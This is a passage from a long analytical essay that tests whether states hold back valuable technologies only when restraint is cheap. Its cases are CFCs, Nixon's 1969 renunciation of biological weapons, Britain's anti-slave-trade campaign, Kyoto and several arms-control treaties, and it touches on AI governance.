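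On acid rain, the scheme explained only the pushers, and the other countries mostly did little. The bystanders are the most informative cases for the claim about cost, because they could have cut their emissions cheaply but saw no great reason to do so. West Germany changed its position in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their own forests were suffering. This changed the benefit of action but not the cost. A scheme that treats each country as a single decision-maker also misses disputes within governments. Britain's environment department was willing to sign the sulphur agreement, but Prime Minister Thatcher overruled it.

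### A known candidate, a proven product and an expected price

Much of the disagreement about CFCs comes from using "substitute" for three different things. The first is a known candidate, a compound that chemists have good reason to think could replace a CFC. In this sense, substitutes for most uses existed long before 1987, but they were not enough to bring about a limit.

A proven product is one that customers can buy and use safely in real equipment. Pump sprays met this standard in the 1970s and HCFC-22 met it for some foams, but proven substitutes for refrigeration came later. DuPont researchers had filed 20 patents on HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989, and the company sold its first mixtures in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*. A government that insisted on proven products for every use would not have signed the Montreal Protocol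 in 1987.

Officials instead had an estimated ceiling on the cost. Estimates for individual chemicals looked alarming. Dugoua cites a 1983 forecast that merely holding CFC production at 1980 levels would raise prices by 500% to 1,000%. For the country as a whole, however, Moore said the first steps would cost at most $13 billion, and perhaps much less if substitutes turned out cheaper than expected. A ceiling was possible because conservation and recycling could deliver much of the first reduction even if the new substitutes were late. The EPA's 1988 analysis gave no comparable figure for giving up CFCs entirely. Its most stringent option was an 80% cut, and governments did not agree to a complete ban until 1990.

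## Were biological weapons given up because they were of little military use?

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. No treaty required this, and the Soviet Union had promised nothing in return. The usual explanation is that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones. The cost of restraint, V − A, was close to zero because the decision left the nuclear arsenal in place as an alternative.

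No market sets a price on a weapon, so officials had to judge its value themselves. Much of their reasoning is public, because the government has released reports and minutes from the review that preceded Nixon's decision. The officials believed, wrongly, that no country had used biological weapons in modern times. Japanese aircraft had dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese towns in 1940, as the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker recounts in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Those attacks make the decision a less clear case of early action, though nobody had used biological weapons on anything like the scale that the American programme made possible.

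### What the United States had in 1969

The American arsenal included two diseases meant to kill, anthrax and tularemia, and three meant to make people too ill to fight: brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) also lists two crop diseases and two toxins (poisons that living organisms produce). The agents did not keep well, so the Army replaced them every year. It researched them at Fort Detrick in Maryland and manufactured them at Pine Bluff in Arkansas.

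The doctrine of the time was to use the lethal agents to deter a biological attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. The president could also authorise the first use of incapacitating agents and crop diseases, though policy on this was vague. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the main report of the review, acknowledges that no document set out national policy in full.

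By giving up biological weapons, the United States stood to lose mainly its ability to produce them quickly. Pine Bluff could begin production within 30 days, whereas starting again from scratch would take two to three years. The military had only eight aircraft sprayers and no missiles for delivering germs. A 1970 inventory included 220 pounds of anthrax, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), while the country's chemical agents came to about 30,000 tons. But weight is a poor guide to military value, since a small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles.

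The biological weapons programme cost very little to keep. Of the $36.4 million spent each year, $29.4 million went on research and the other $7 million on replenishing the stocks and running the pilot plant. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff cited the low cost as a reason to keep the weapons. It also complicates the usual explanation that the weapons were given up because they were of little military use. A weapon that costs $7 million a year is worth having even if it adds only slightly to a country's strength, so officials who wanted to give it up must also have thought that keeping it did some harm.

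### The arguments inside the government

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for the review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the chemical and biological programmes. Officials eventually gave Nixon four options. He could keep the full biological arsenal, keep only the incapacitating agents, do research for both attack and defence, or do it for defence alone.

The Joint Chiefs wanted the full arsenal. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy put their case at a meeting on 30 October (minutes reprinted in Mauroni 2014, *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*). He argued that biological weapons would be highly effective against civilians and would give the president more flexibility in how to respond. He also argued that if a future treaty strictly limited nuclear arms, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. He described an attack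 on an island with an agent that would cause a high fever within two to four days and keep its victims ill for a week or more.

Civilian officials worried about how slowly biological weapons work. A disease takes time to incubate, so it is of little help to a commander who needs quick results and even less suited to retaliation. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, pointed out that the United States would lose time detecting an attack, delivering its reply and waiting for the reply to take effect. The military had no system for detecting a biological attack and no prospect of one. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, thought incubation might take two weeks and retaliation another two.

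The scientists also doubted that the weapons were reliable. Vincent McRae of the White House science office said that commanders would rarely choose them, because nobody could be sure how people would respond to a given dose. He thought the government had little data on how well the weapons would work even against an island. A panel of presidential science advisers had already recommended that the United States destroy its stocks. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, gave him studies that found the weapons risky and of limited use.

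Officials disagreed about whether the area affected by a biological agent could be controlled. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group listed uncertainty about this area as an argument against lethal agents. But according to a footnote to the same passage, the tests done by then suggested that control was possible in anything short of a strategic attack.

On 17 November Kissinger told Nixon that every agency except the Joint Chiefs favoured research for defence alone. When the National Security Council met the next day, General Earle Wheeler, the Chiefs' chairman, began by arguing that the United States must keep its stockpile. He later conceded that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and asked for a minimal research programme aimed at defence. Laird said that biological weapons did not deter anyone and that the country should renounce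 them.

### Did nuclear weapons make them unnecessary?

At the October meeting, Kissinger asked why the United States would need biological weapons in a war where it was using nuclear ones. Ronald Spiers of the State Department could imagine circumstances in which the United States might use germs first, almost as a strategic weapon, but he thought it would use nuclear weapons in those circumstances too. If he was right, the biological arsenal added nothing in the situations where it would have been most powerful.

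Mauroni calls this explanation popular but insufficient. If an enemy used germs against American troops, a president with no equivalent weapon might have to choose between a nuclear strike and a reply that was too weak. Wheeler raised the same problem with Nixon, warning that a nuclear response risked escalation. The government had still not settled the question more than a year after the decision. In February 1971 the NSC Under Secretaries Committee's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* (1971) called for a study of what would deter a chemical or biological attack.

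The treatment of chemical weapons is a better test. Their opponents also argued that the nuclear arsenal was a sufficient deterrent, yet Nixon kept them. Both decisions came out of the same review in the same month, so the nuclear arsenal alone cannot explain why he gave up only biological weapons.

Speed probably explains why the United States gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones. Most chemical agents act fast enough to affect a battle. The threat of chemical retaliation would also force an enemy to fight in the same cumbersome protective clothing as American troops. Supporters of chemical weapons valued them as an option between conventional and nuclear war, and DuBridge told the Council that he would rather respond with chemicals than with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons therefore had two substitutes, nuclear weapons for attacking cities and chemical weapons for the battlefield.

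Neither substitute was new in 1969. The United States had both when it built the Pine Bluff plant in 1953. In 1959, President Eisenhower's government adopted a policy that allowed for using biological weapons wherever they would make American forces more effective. Research spending peaked at $39 million in the 1964 fiscal year, and the Defense Department had cut it to about $30 million by the time of the review. Because the substitutes had been available for years, they cannot explain why the government acted when it did. The same is true of the CFC substitutes that chemists already knew about in 1981.

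### The field trials and the message to poorer states

Nixon publicly justified the decision by describing the effects of biological weapons as unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable. Tucker considers this demonstrably false. In 1964 the military ran 20 night-time trials in the Pacific under the name Shady Grove. In each, a jet released a cloud of infectious bacteria, which the wind carried over caged monkeys on tugboats. The largest cloud was 32 miles long and travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. Tucker concludes from such trials that the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of weather and that an attack could reach the population of a whole city. A global epidemic was unlikely, because none of the American agents spread from person to person.

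The trials are strong evidence that the weapons worked, but much weaker evidence that the United States needed them, since a weapon can kill on a huge scale and still add little to a nuclear arsenal. They also only partly answered McRae's doubt, because a commander planning an invasion needs to know how many defenders will be ill on a particular morning, and illness in monkeys is an imperfect guide to that.

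Biological weapons are worth more to a country without nuclear weapons, because its best alternative is much worse. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a state could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group noted that a crude capability need not be expensive. The United States may therefore have had more to fear from the spread of these weapons than to gain from its own. Tucker, in Issues in Science and Technology, finds it plausible that defence planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb". On this view, Nixon's renunciation was partly a misleading signal to other governments that biological weapons were not worth the effort.

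If Tucker is right, Nixon's public statements are poor evidence of what his government believed. The secret papers are more reliable, since they weren't written to mislead a foreign audience, and they contain many of the same doubts about the weapons. Kissinger's options paper for Nixon gave several reasons for keeping only a research programme, including the nuclear deterrent, the uncertain effects of the weapons and the risk of escalation. Proliferation was not among them. I think the officials' low opinion of the weapons was sincere, and that discouraging other states was at most an added benefit. Even so, that benefit would help to explain why they gave up weapons that cost so little to keep.

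### What Nixon kept

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) contains Nixon's instructions. These and the decision on toxins three months later follow fairly closely the officials' views of how useful each weapon was.

| Weapon | How useful officials thought it was | What Nixon decided |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal biological agents | Slow, hard to control and unnecessary for deterrence | Gave up all use and ordered plans for disposal |
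| Incapacitating biological agents | Possibly helpful in a landing, doubtful for retaliation | Gave up all use and ordered plans for disposal |
| Toxins | Only one worth more research, in the Joint Chiefs' view | Gave up all use in February 1970 |
| Incapacitating chemicals | Existing agent too unpredictable | Gave up first use |
| Lethal chemicals | Needed to deter or answer a chemical attack | Gave up first use but kept stocks for retaliation |
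| Tear gas and herbicides | Effective in Vietnam | Kept, including first use |

The most telling item is tear gas, which American forces in Vietnam had used to drive enemy soldiers out of bunkers and caves and to suppress fire around helicopter landing zones. They had used 1,600 tons of it in 18 months. Tear gas also caused the most legal trouble, because most governments thought the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, covered it. The United States had signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Nixon asked the Senate to approve it in August 1970, on the understanding that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides.

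Nixon's position on tear gas and herbicides held up ratification of the Geneva Protocol for years. Kissinger told President Ford in *Geneva Protocol* that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee still disagreed and was unlikely to change its position unless the administration did. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Report on the Geneva Protocol of 1925* had described the choice as one between the military usefulness of these agents and the political damage from keeping them. Under Ford, with American troops out of Vietnam, the balance between the two changed. Kissinger reported in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 279* that the president was ready to renounce first use of tear gas and herbicides, with some exceptions.

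Toxins fit the pattern less well. They come from living organisms but cannot reproduce, so officials could have classed them as either biological or chemical weapons, and Nixon's announcement had not mentioned them. DuBridge thought they were chemicals, a classification that would have allowed the military to keep them for retaliation. The stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin, the one the Joint Chiefs thought worth more research.

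The Chiefs wanted to keep the option of stockpiling toxins, whether they came from bacteria or from chemical synthesis. The Secretary of Defense's office supported research into synthesis, since the country could not yet make toxins that way. Nixon overruled both and gave up toxins however they were made. Their limited military use may have made this easier, but the Chiefs did see some value in one toxin. Nixon probably also gave them up because producing them would have meant running bacterial plants after he had promised to give up germ warfare.

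In 1975 Senate investigators learned that the CIA had not complied and had kept a small stock of toxins and biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax. According to Wampler, the agency had long stored such agents for use in assassinations. Slow, invisible poisons are much better suited to killing one person secretly than to winning a battle, and an official at the October meeting had said that the best use of biological weapons would be clandestine. The CIA's exception therefore supports the claim about usefulness.

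### Criticism of the war and moral revulsion

The Vietnam War helps explain the timing. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of herbicides and tear gas, and in 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah had killed about 3,000 sheep. Nixon told the Council that public relations were very important. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved it.

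But the critics mainly targeted weapons that American forces were using, and Nixon kept those while giving up weapons that nobody was using. Criticism explains why the government wanted to make some concession in 1969, and the low military usefulness of biological weapons explains why it chose this one.

Biological weapons were also a political liability to the chemical weapons programme, which the Pentagon valued more. Laird complained to the Council that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare, which he thought necessary for deterrence. According to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, he had already told his staff to stop using the term "CBW", which lumped the two programmes together. I find this the best answer to the puzzle of the $7 million, because it means that keeping the biological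 arsenal had a military drawback as well as a small military benefit.

Moral revulsion is harder to separate from the other reasons. Tucker thinks an old aversion to poison and disease has done much to keep countries from using biological weapons. Traces of it appear in the review, as when Laird told Kissinger, the day before the Council met, that nobody could support biological warfare, though people could support biological research. But the United States had developed the weapons for more than 25 years despite this aversion. The aversion probably lowered the weapons' value by making them unpopular and hard to use, rather than acting as a separate reason to give them up.

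### The Soviet Union and a treaty without inspections

In July 1969 Britain had proposed a treaty that would ban biological weapons but include no on-site inspections. Vannoy said that the United States could not detect secret production without them. But the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group still saw a strong argument for the treaty, which was that if the country was going to limit itself to research anyway, an agreement would leave it no less secure and might restrain others. Nixon endorsed the aims of the British draft, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972.

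The Convention bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons but permits defensive research. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) reports that no treaty on biological warfare yet has mandatory verification. The United States could accept a ban without verification because it had already decided that restraint was worthwhile whatever other countries did. As in Barrett's model, a country in that position has no reason to free ride. But this is true of a rival only if it has also decided that restraint is worthwhile regardless of what others do.

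The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928 and eventually became far larger and broader than any other. The 1979 release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk was the deadliest accident in any biological weapons programme of the Cold War.

The Soviet Union's decision to keep biological weapons is a serious problem for the claim that nuclear weapons made them redundant. The Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal too, and a chemical one that American officials considered large. If biological weapons added little military value for any nuclear power, Soviet leaders should have been glad to give them up. The American and Soviet governments had much the same substitutes but made opposite decisions, so the value of the weapons must have depended on what each side planned and feared.

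Soviet fears had some basis. In 1964 the retired head of the American programme had said that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. Nixon's order also allowed research into offensive methods where defence required it, and such research can look much like a weapons programme to outsiders. Wampler suggests that the discovery of the CIA's stock was probably another motive for the Soviet effort. But the stock came to light only in 1975, so it cannot explain why the Soviet Union broke the treaty from the start. A simpler possibility is that a secret arsenal seemed more valuable to Soviet leaders once their main rival had destroyed its weapons.

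American officials knew little about any of this. Richard Helms, the CIA director, planned to tell the Council that knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was very limited. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group thought the Soviet Union unlikely to start a strategic attack with biological weapons, but acknowledged that its information on these was much less firm than on chemical weapons. The officials could treat R, the loss to rivals, as small without knowing what the Soviet Union was doing, because they expected to answer a biological attack by other means, an expectation that was never tested in war.

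The violation does not make the renunciation a mistake. Ed Regis, whose history of the American programme Tucker was reviewing, calls Nixon's decision naive and a grand failure. Tucker thinks this is too harsh and believes that many more states would have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. His claim is hard to check because the United States gave them up. But to support his verdict, Regis would have to show that an American arsenal would have restrained the Soviet Union, and the Soviet programme had already existed alongside one for more than 25 years.

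## When have states held back at high cost?

Governments gave up fairly little when they abandoned CFCs and biological weapons, so neither case shows what they would have done if the loss had been large. The best-documented case of costly restraint is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade from 1807 to 1867. The slave trade was a business rather than a technology, but Britain gave up something very valuable while its rivals carried on, and its politicians knew roughly what they were losing.

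### What the campaign cost Britain

Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, and in 1805–06 British colonies, which relied on slave labour, grew 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in its colonies. The navy also tried to stop other countries' slave ships. Adding up several kinds of loss, Kaufmann and Pape estimate that all this cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years.

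| Source of loss | % of national income (yearly average, 1808–67) |
|---|---|
| The slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |
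| Total as published | 1.78 |

The items add up to 1.95%, and they match the published total only without the exports to West Africa. Perhaps those exports overlap with the supplies to slave traders.

A larger uncertainty is how much of the lost trade was a real loss, since the ships and money that left the slave trade could earn something elsewhere. Kaufmann and Pape do not print their calculations, so it is unclear whether they allowed for this. The costs that do not depend on lost business (compensation, customs revenue, sugar prices and the suppression effort) come to 0.46% of national income. Even this is twice the 0.23% that rich countries gave between 1975 and 1996 in untied development aid, which recipients need not spend on the donor's goods.

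About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease. It caused a long quarrel with France over the right to search ships, a war scare with the United States and a short undeclared war with Brazil. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

The British could foresee much of this. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield told Parliament that they expected to lose exports to Africa but wanted the slave trade abolished anyway. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave owners, about 5% of GDP according to *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Paying it off was expected to require a 4% rise in all taxes for ten years. Abolitionist leaders tended to play down the costs, and they wrongly predicted that other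 countries would soon follow. The decision of 1807 therefore rested partly on a mistake, but by the 1830s it was clear that other countries had not followed, and Britain then expanded its patrols.

### Why British governments kept paying

The movement's core was Dissenters, Protestants such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers who did not belong to the Church of England. Kaufmann and Pape argue that they accepted such high costs less out of sympathy for distant strangers than because they saw slavery as part of a wider corruption of English life, along with aristocratic rule and the privileges of the established Church. Many believed that God would punish the whole nation for it. Anyone who expected national ruin would have thought 1.8% of income a reasonable price, so even this case fits a broad version of cost-benefit reasoning, though not the claim that governments act only when restraint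 is cheap.

The three largest groups of Dissenters made up only about 3.5% of English adults in 1807 and 6% by the mid-1830s. Kaufmann and Pape explain their success by a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two factions vote for each other's favourite measures. The abolitionists disagreed among themselves about most other issues and had no votes to trade, but a ruling party could still gain popularity and legitimacy by adopting their cause. In 1807 conservatives found it easier to give way on the slave trade than on parliamentary reform, partly because most of the effects would be overseas.

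After Britain's electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters. The gap between the two main parties was usually much smaller than that, so neither could safely abandon the antislavery campaign. In 1841 the Whig government proposed ending the higher duties on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. The government fell after 33 of its MPs deserted it.

Cost still limited how far Britain would go against slavery. The sugar duties were costing British consumers at least £5 million a year, and in 1846 Parliament equalised them. Cheap slave-grown sugar came in, planters in Brazil and Cuba bought more slaves, and exports of slaves from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 a year. This was the only time mass opposition defeated the abolitionists, and it was over a cost that every household could see in the price of sugar.

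The naval patrols, which took up more than 14% of the fleet at their peak around 1850, survived votes in Parliament on whether to end them. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, whose work is described on Marginal Revolution, studied those votes and found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main factor explaining support for the patrols. This is compatible with Kaufmann and Pape's account, in which close elections gave power to a committed minority.

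Gwee and Tan also found that the patrols were at best modestly effective. They freed some 150,000 people, but the large fall in the trade came when Brazil banned slave imports in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80% of the trade, but their figure includes the effect of Brazil's ban, which followed British attacks on slave ships in Brazilian harbours.

Britain abolished its slave trade only after the harm was clear. Traders had brought 771,000 slaves to the Americas in the 1790s alone. Britain was also unusually safe at the time, since its navy had destroyed French and Spanish naval power at Trafalgar in 1805. Abolition made the country poorer than it would have been, but did not require it to give up a weapon.

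### Three valuable technologies that people held back

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, studied three newer technologies that could have created great value but that people pursued slowly or not at all. A colleague drew lessons from these cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* and warned that some of the lessons were very speculative.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
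|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to offset global warming | $1–10 trillion a year, for $1–10 billion a year in costs | Opposition from climate scientists and activists, even to research |
| Nuclear power | In some countries, tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives | Bans, as in Italy, and safety rules that raised US construction costs tenfold |
| Human challenge trials of covid vaccines, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers | Many thousands of lives and billions or trillions of dollars | Ethical concerns, enforced by review boards |

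These sums are larger than most estimates of what CFCs were worth. The geoengineering figure, however, is for a technology that nobody has used at scale, and it would be lower if spraying particles into the upper atmosphere had serious side effects.

It is also unclear who could have captured the value. Covid vaccines that arrived a month earlier would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more, because demand was not changing that quickly. Much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power would have gone to people breathing cleaner air. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, since the temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. But some of the gains would have gone to identifiable buyers and firms. Switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens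 of billions of dollars a year, and drug companies spend billions on trials.

The losses from restraint are even less visible to regulators because the public blames them when they approve something that goes wrong, but seldom when they block something useful. Restraint can therefore do society great harm with almost no consequences for the official who imposes it.

Social norms added to the pressure. A drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers would have risked a fine, its standing in medicine, and perhaps its existence. Disapproval among scientists suppressed geoengineering research with little help from the law. Such a norm can depend on very few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years.

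Holding a technology back also makes it look less valuable. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then began to slow construction, and the industry lost chances to learn. Opponents of geoengineering point out that nobody has shown it is safe, but they have also blocked small experiments that might settle the question. Maas warned that abandoned technologies look unworkable in hindsight, which may be because a technology stays expensive and unproven when nobody develops it.

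AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering, and cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as a sign that companies expect this too. If this is right, norms and regulations would face much stronger commercial pressure than in Heninger's cases.

### Did cost decide between Montreal and Kyoto?

The United States accepted the Montreal Protocol and refused the Kyoto Protocol. Sunstein gives estimates of each treaty's effects on Americans, using EPA figures for Montreal and figures based on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto.

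| Effect on the United States, $ billion | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 21 | 325 |
| Benefit with the treaty in force | 3,575 | 12 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | −313 |
| Benefit if the United States acted alone | 1,373 | 0 |

Kyoto's benefit was so small because the treaty would have done little to slow warming. It set no emissions limits for China, India or other developing countries, and Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to lower the temperature in 2100 by only 0.03°C. They also expected the United States to suffer less from climate change than most countries.

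The table shows why American officials might prefer one treaty to the other, but it is weak evidence that Montreal succeeded because it was cheap. The benefits of giving up CFCs would still have been about 11 times the cost if Montreal had been as expensive as Kyoto, and Kyoto would have cost the United States more than it was worth even at Montreal's price. On these figures, the gap in benefits was enough to decide both cases. Cost may still have mattered, because companies and voters fight an expensive rule harder than a cheap one, whatever its benefits. Sunstein thinks Montreal's low expected cost did reduce such resistance.

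Estimates of the cost of Kyoto varied enormously. Nordhaus and Boyer's figures range from $91 billion, if countries could trade emission permits worldwide, to $852 billion without effective trading. An early analysis by the Clinton administration put the cost to the average family at $70 to $110 a year in higher energy bills. An industry-funded study put it at $2,700 per household, which Sunstein considers wildly inflated. *Benefits & Costs of Kyoto* (1999) noted that some studies found the United States could meet its target at negligible or modest cost, while others described the treaty as economic disarmament. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, concluded that the total benefits should exceed the costs if countries made the cuts in the cheapest way, but warned that the treaty might still prove very costly.

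Sunstein does not endorse these figures and relies only on what officials believed. Daniel Magraw, a US government official for most of the 1990s, disputes even this use of them. Magraw (2008), *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, calls cost-benefit analyses of Kyoto too speculative and incomplete to be meaningful, because nobody could put a probability or a price on events such as the Gulf Stream stopping. He also says that no commonly accepted analysis did much to shape American policy. When one of his staff asked President Bush why he would not sign Kyoto, Bush reportedly answered, "It wouldn't be cool." Magraw's alternative explanations include a Congress hostile to regulation, bitter partisanship and the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry.

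Magraw gives good reasons to distrust the exact numbers, but a rough belief that the treaty would be expensive still seems to have mattered. In 1997, months before negotiators finished the treaty, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution opposing any agreement likely to seriously harm the American economy. The resolution also objected to exempting developing countries, so we can't tell from the vote how much each concern mattered. A cheaper treaty might not have been enough to win American support. Orszag and Dinan (2008), economists at the Congressional Budget Office, agree with Sunstein that a worldwide system of financial incentives would lower the cost of cutting emissions, but doubt it would do much to change which countries benefit.

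The countries that ratified Kyoto provide few examples of costly restraint. Russia promised to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level when they had already fallen 30% below it. Germany and Britain had already made much of their promised reductions before they signed, Germany because East German industry had collapsed. By 2003 many countries with harder targets were far from meeting them. Canada had promised a 6% cut, but its emissions had risen by 24%, and it later withdrew from the treaty.

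### Weapons without a substitute

Military rivalry makes restraint harder because a country that gives up a weapon may face an enemy who keeps it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. They looked in particular for limits that other countries could verify, and none of the arms control treaties they list since the mid-nineteenth century placed such limits on the major powers' development of a technology of this kind.

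The best-known apparent exceptions fail one or more of these conditions. The countries that ended their nuclear weapons programmes were mostly smaller powers, and many had a nuclear-armed ally's protection as a substitute. Biological weapons had substitutes too, as the American decision of 1969 showed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but it limited deployment rather than development, and the superpowers had largely lost interest in such weapons by then.

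The United States and Russia agreed to reduce their stocks of nuclear warheads. But Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that once each side could retaliate after a surprise attack, an extra warhead added little military value. States may therefore lose little by reducing their stocks of an enormously destructive weapon, even when giving it up altogether would be a significant loss.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the treaty hardest to reconcile with their claim, though they list it as a precedent for international verification. It bans the development of chemical weapons, provides for inspections, and includes the United States, Russia and China. Nixon had kept lethal chemical weapons in 1969 because officials thought them useful. The claim holds only if nuclear and modern conventional weapons had become good enough substitutes by 1993, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

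Because "powerful" and "ready substitute" have no agreed measure, defenders of the claim can explain away any exception by saying that the weapon was never much use. Maas's warning about hindsight also applies here. A fair test has to examine what governments thought a weapon was worth before they gave it up, and what they did when its value changed.

### Missile defence, submarines and blinding lasers

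In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build no more than two sites each for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles, and they later reduced the limit to one. The treaty also forbade them to develop or test missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, although Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it as a limit on deployment. Two military rivals therefore used a binding treaty to restrict the development of a technology at an early stage.

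The missile defences that the United States and the Soviet Union gave up under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not look very valuable. An attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors, and both countries could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. The United States closed the one site the treaty allowed it to keep in 1976. It withdrew from the treaty in 2002, when, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, missile defence had begun to look viable. This supports their claim, since the same country left the same treaty once it had more to gain from the weapon. But the Soviet Union had also collapsed by then, and American officials were more worried about missiles from smaller states.

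Submarines had a much higher military value. At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing them, which would have suited it because it had a large surface fleet and many merchant ships to protect. France, which had a weaker fleet, refused. In 1936 the main naval powers agreed instead that a submarine must not normally sink a merchant ship until the people on board were safe, and Germany joined the agreement. Following this rule in war greatly reduced a submarine's military value, because a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main advantage, concealment, and had no room for a ship's crew. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Neither country had another weapon that could do as much damage to the shipping of an island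 enemy.

By contrast, armies gave up little when governments banned blinding lasers. In 1995 governments agreed to a binding ban on laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them on a large scale. Armies could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle an enemy temporarily, and they had many other ways to put a soldier out of action.

Military value alone would predict these outcomes, but other explanations fit them too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compare successful and failed attempts to restrict weapons. They argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and that a ban must also be feasible, which depends on things like how clear the rule is and whether anyone can check compliance.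 People found blinding lasers horrible as well as unnecessary. The missile defence treaty had only two members, and each could watch the other's sites by satellite. Low military value makes a ban more likely to hold, but these cases cannot show how much of the success it explains.

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany held back a valuable weapon, poison gas. Both had large stocks, yet neither used gas against the other on the battlefield, largely because each expected the other to retaliate with gas. This restraint depended on both sides keeping their gas, so it is not a model for an agreement not to develop a weapon in the first place.

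### Was costly restraint early, binding and between rivals?

Britain's campaign disproves the claim that states hold back only when they lose little by it. The claim about early action is narrower, and it matters more for a technology whose worst effects are still to come.

| Case | Cost to the country or to society | Early? | Binding? | Military technology shared with rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
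| Slave trade | High | No | Yes | No |
| Geoengineering | Possibly very high | Yes | Mostly informal | No |
| US nuclear power | High | Partly | Yes | No, the rules covered civilian plants |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Possibly high | No, the rules followed past abuses | Yes | No |
| Missile defence | Low in 1972 | Yes | Yes, until 2002 | Yes |
| Submarine warfare | High in wartime | No | Yes, but states broke it | Yes |
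| Blinding lasers | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes |

American nuclear power comes closest to an exception. Binding safety rules and public opposition were already slowing construction in the 1970s, before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Counting the cost to the whole country, this restraint was early and expensive. But utilities could burn coal or gas instead, and few voters or regulators noticed what they were giving up. The claim is therefore more defensible if "cost" means the cost decision-makers expect to be held responsible for. A government might accept a large loss if it is spread across many people, or if a determined minority holds the balance of power, as the Dissenters did.

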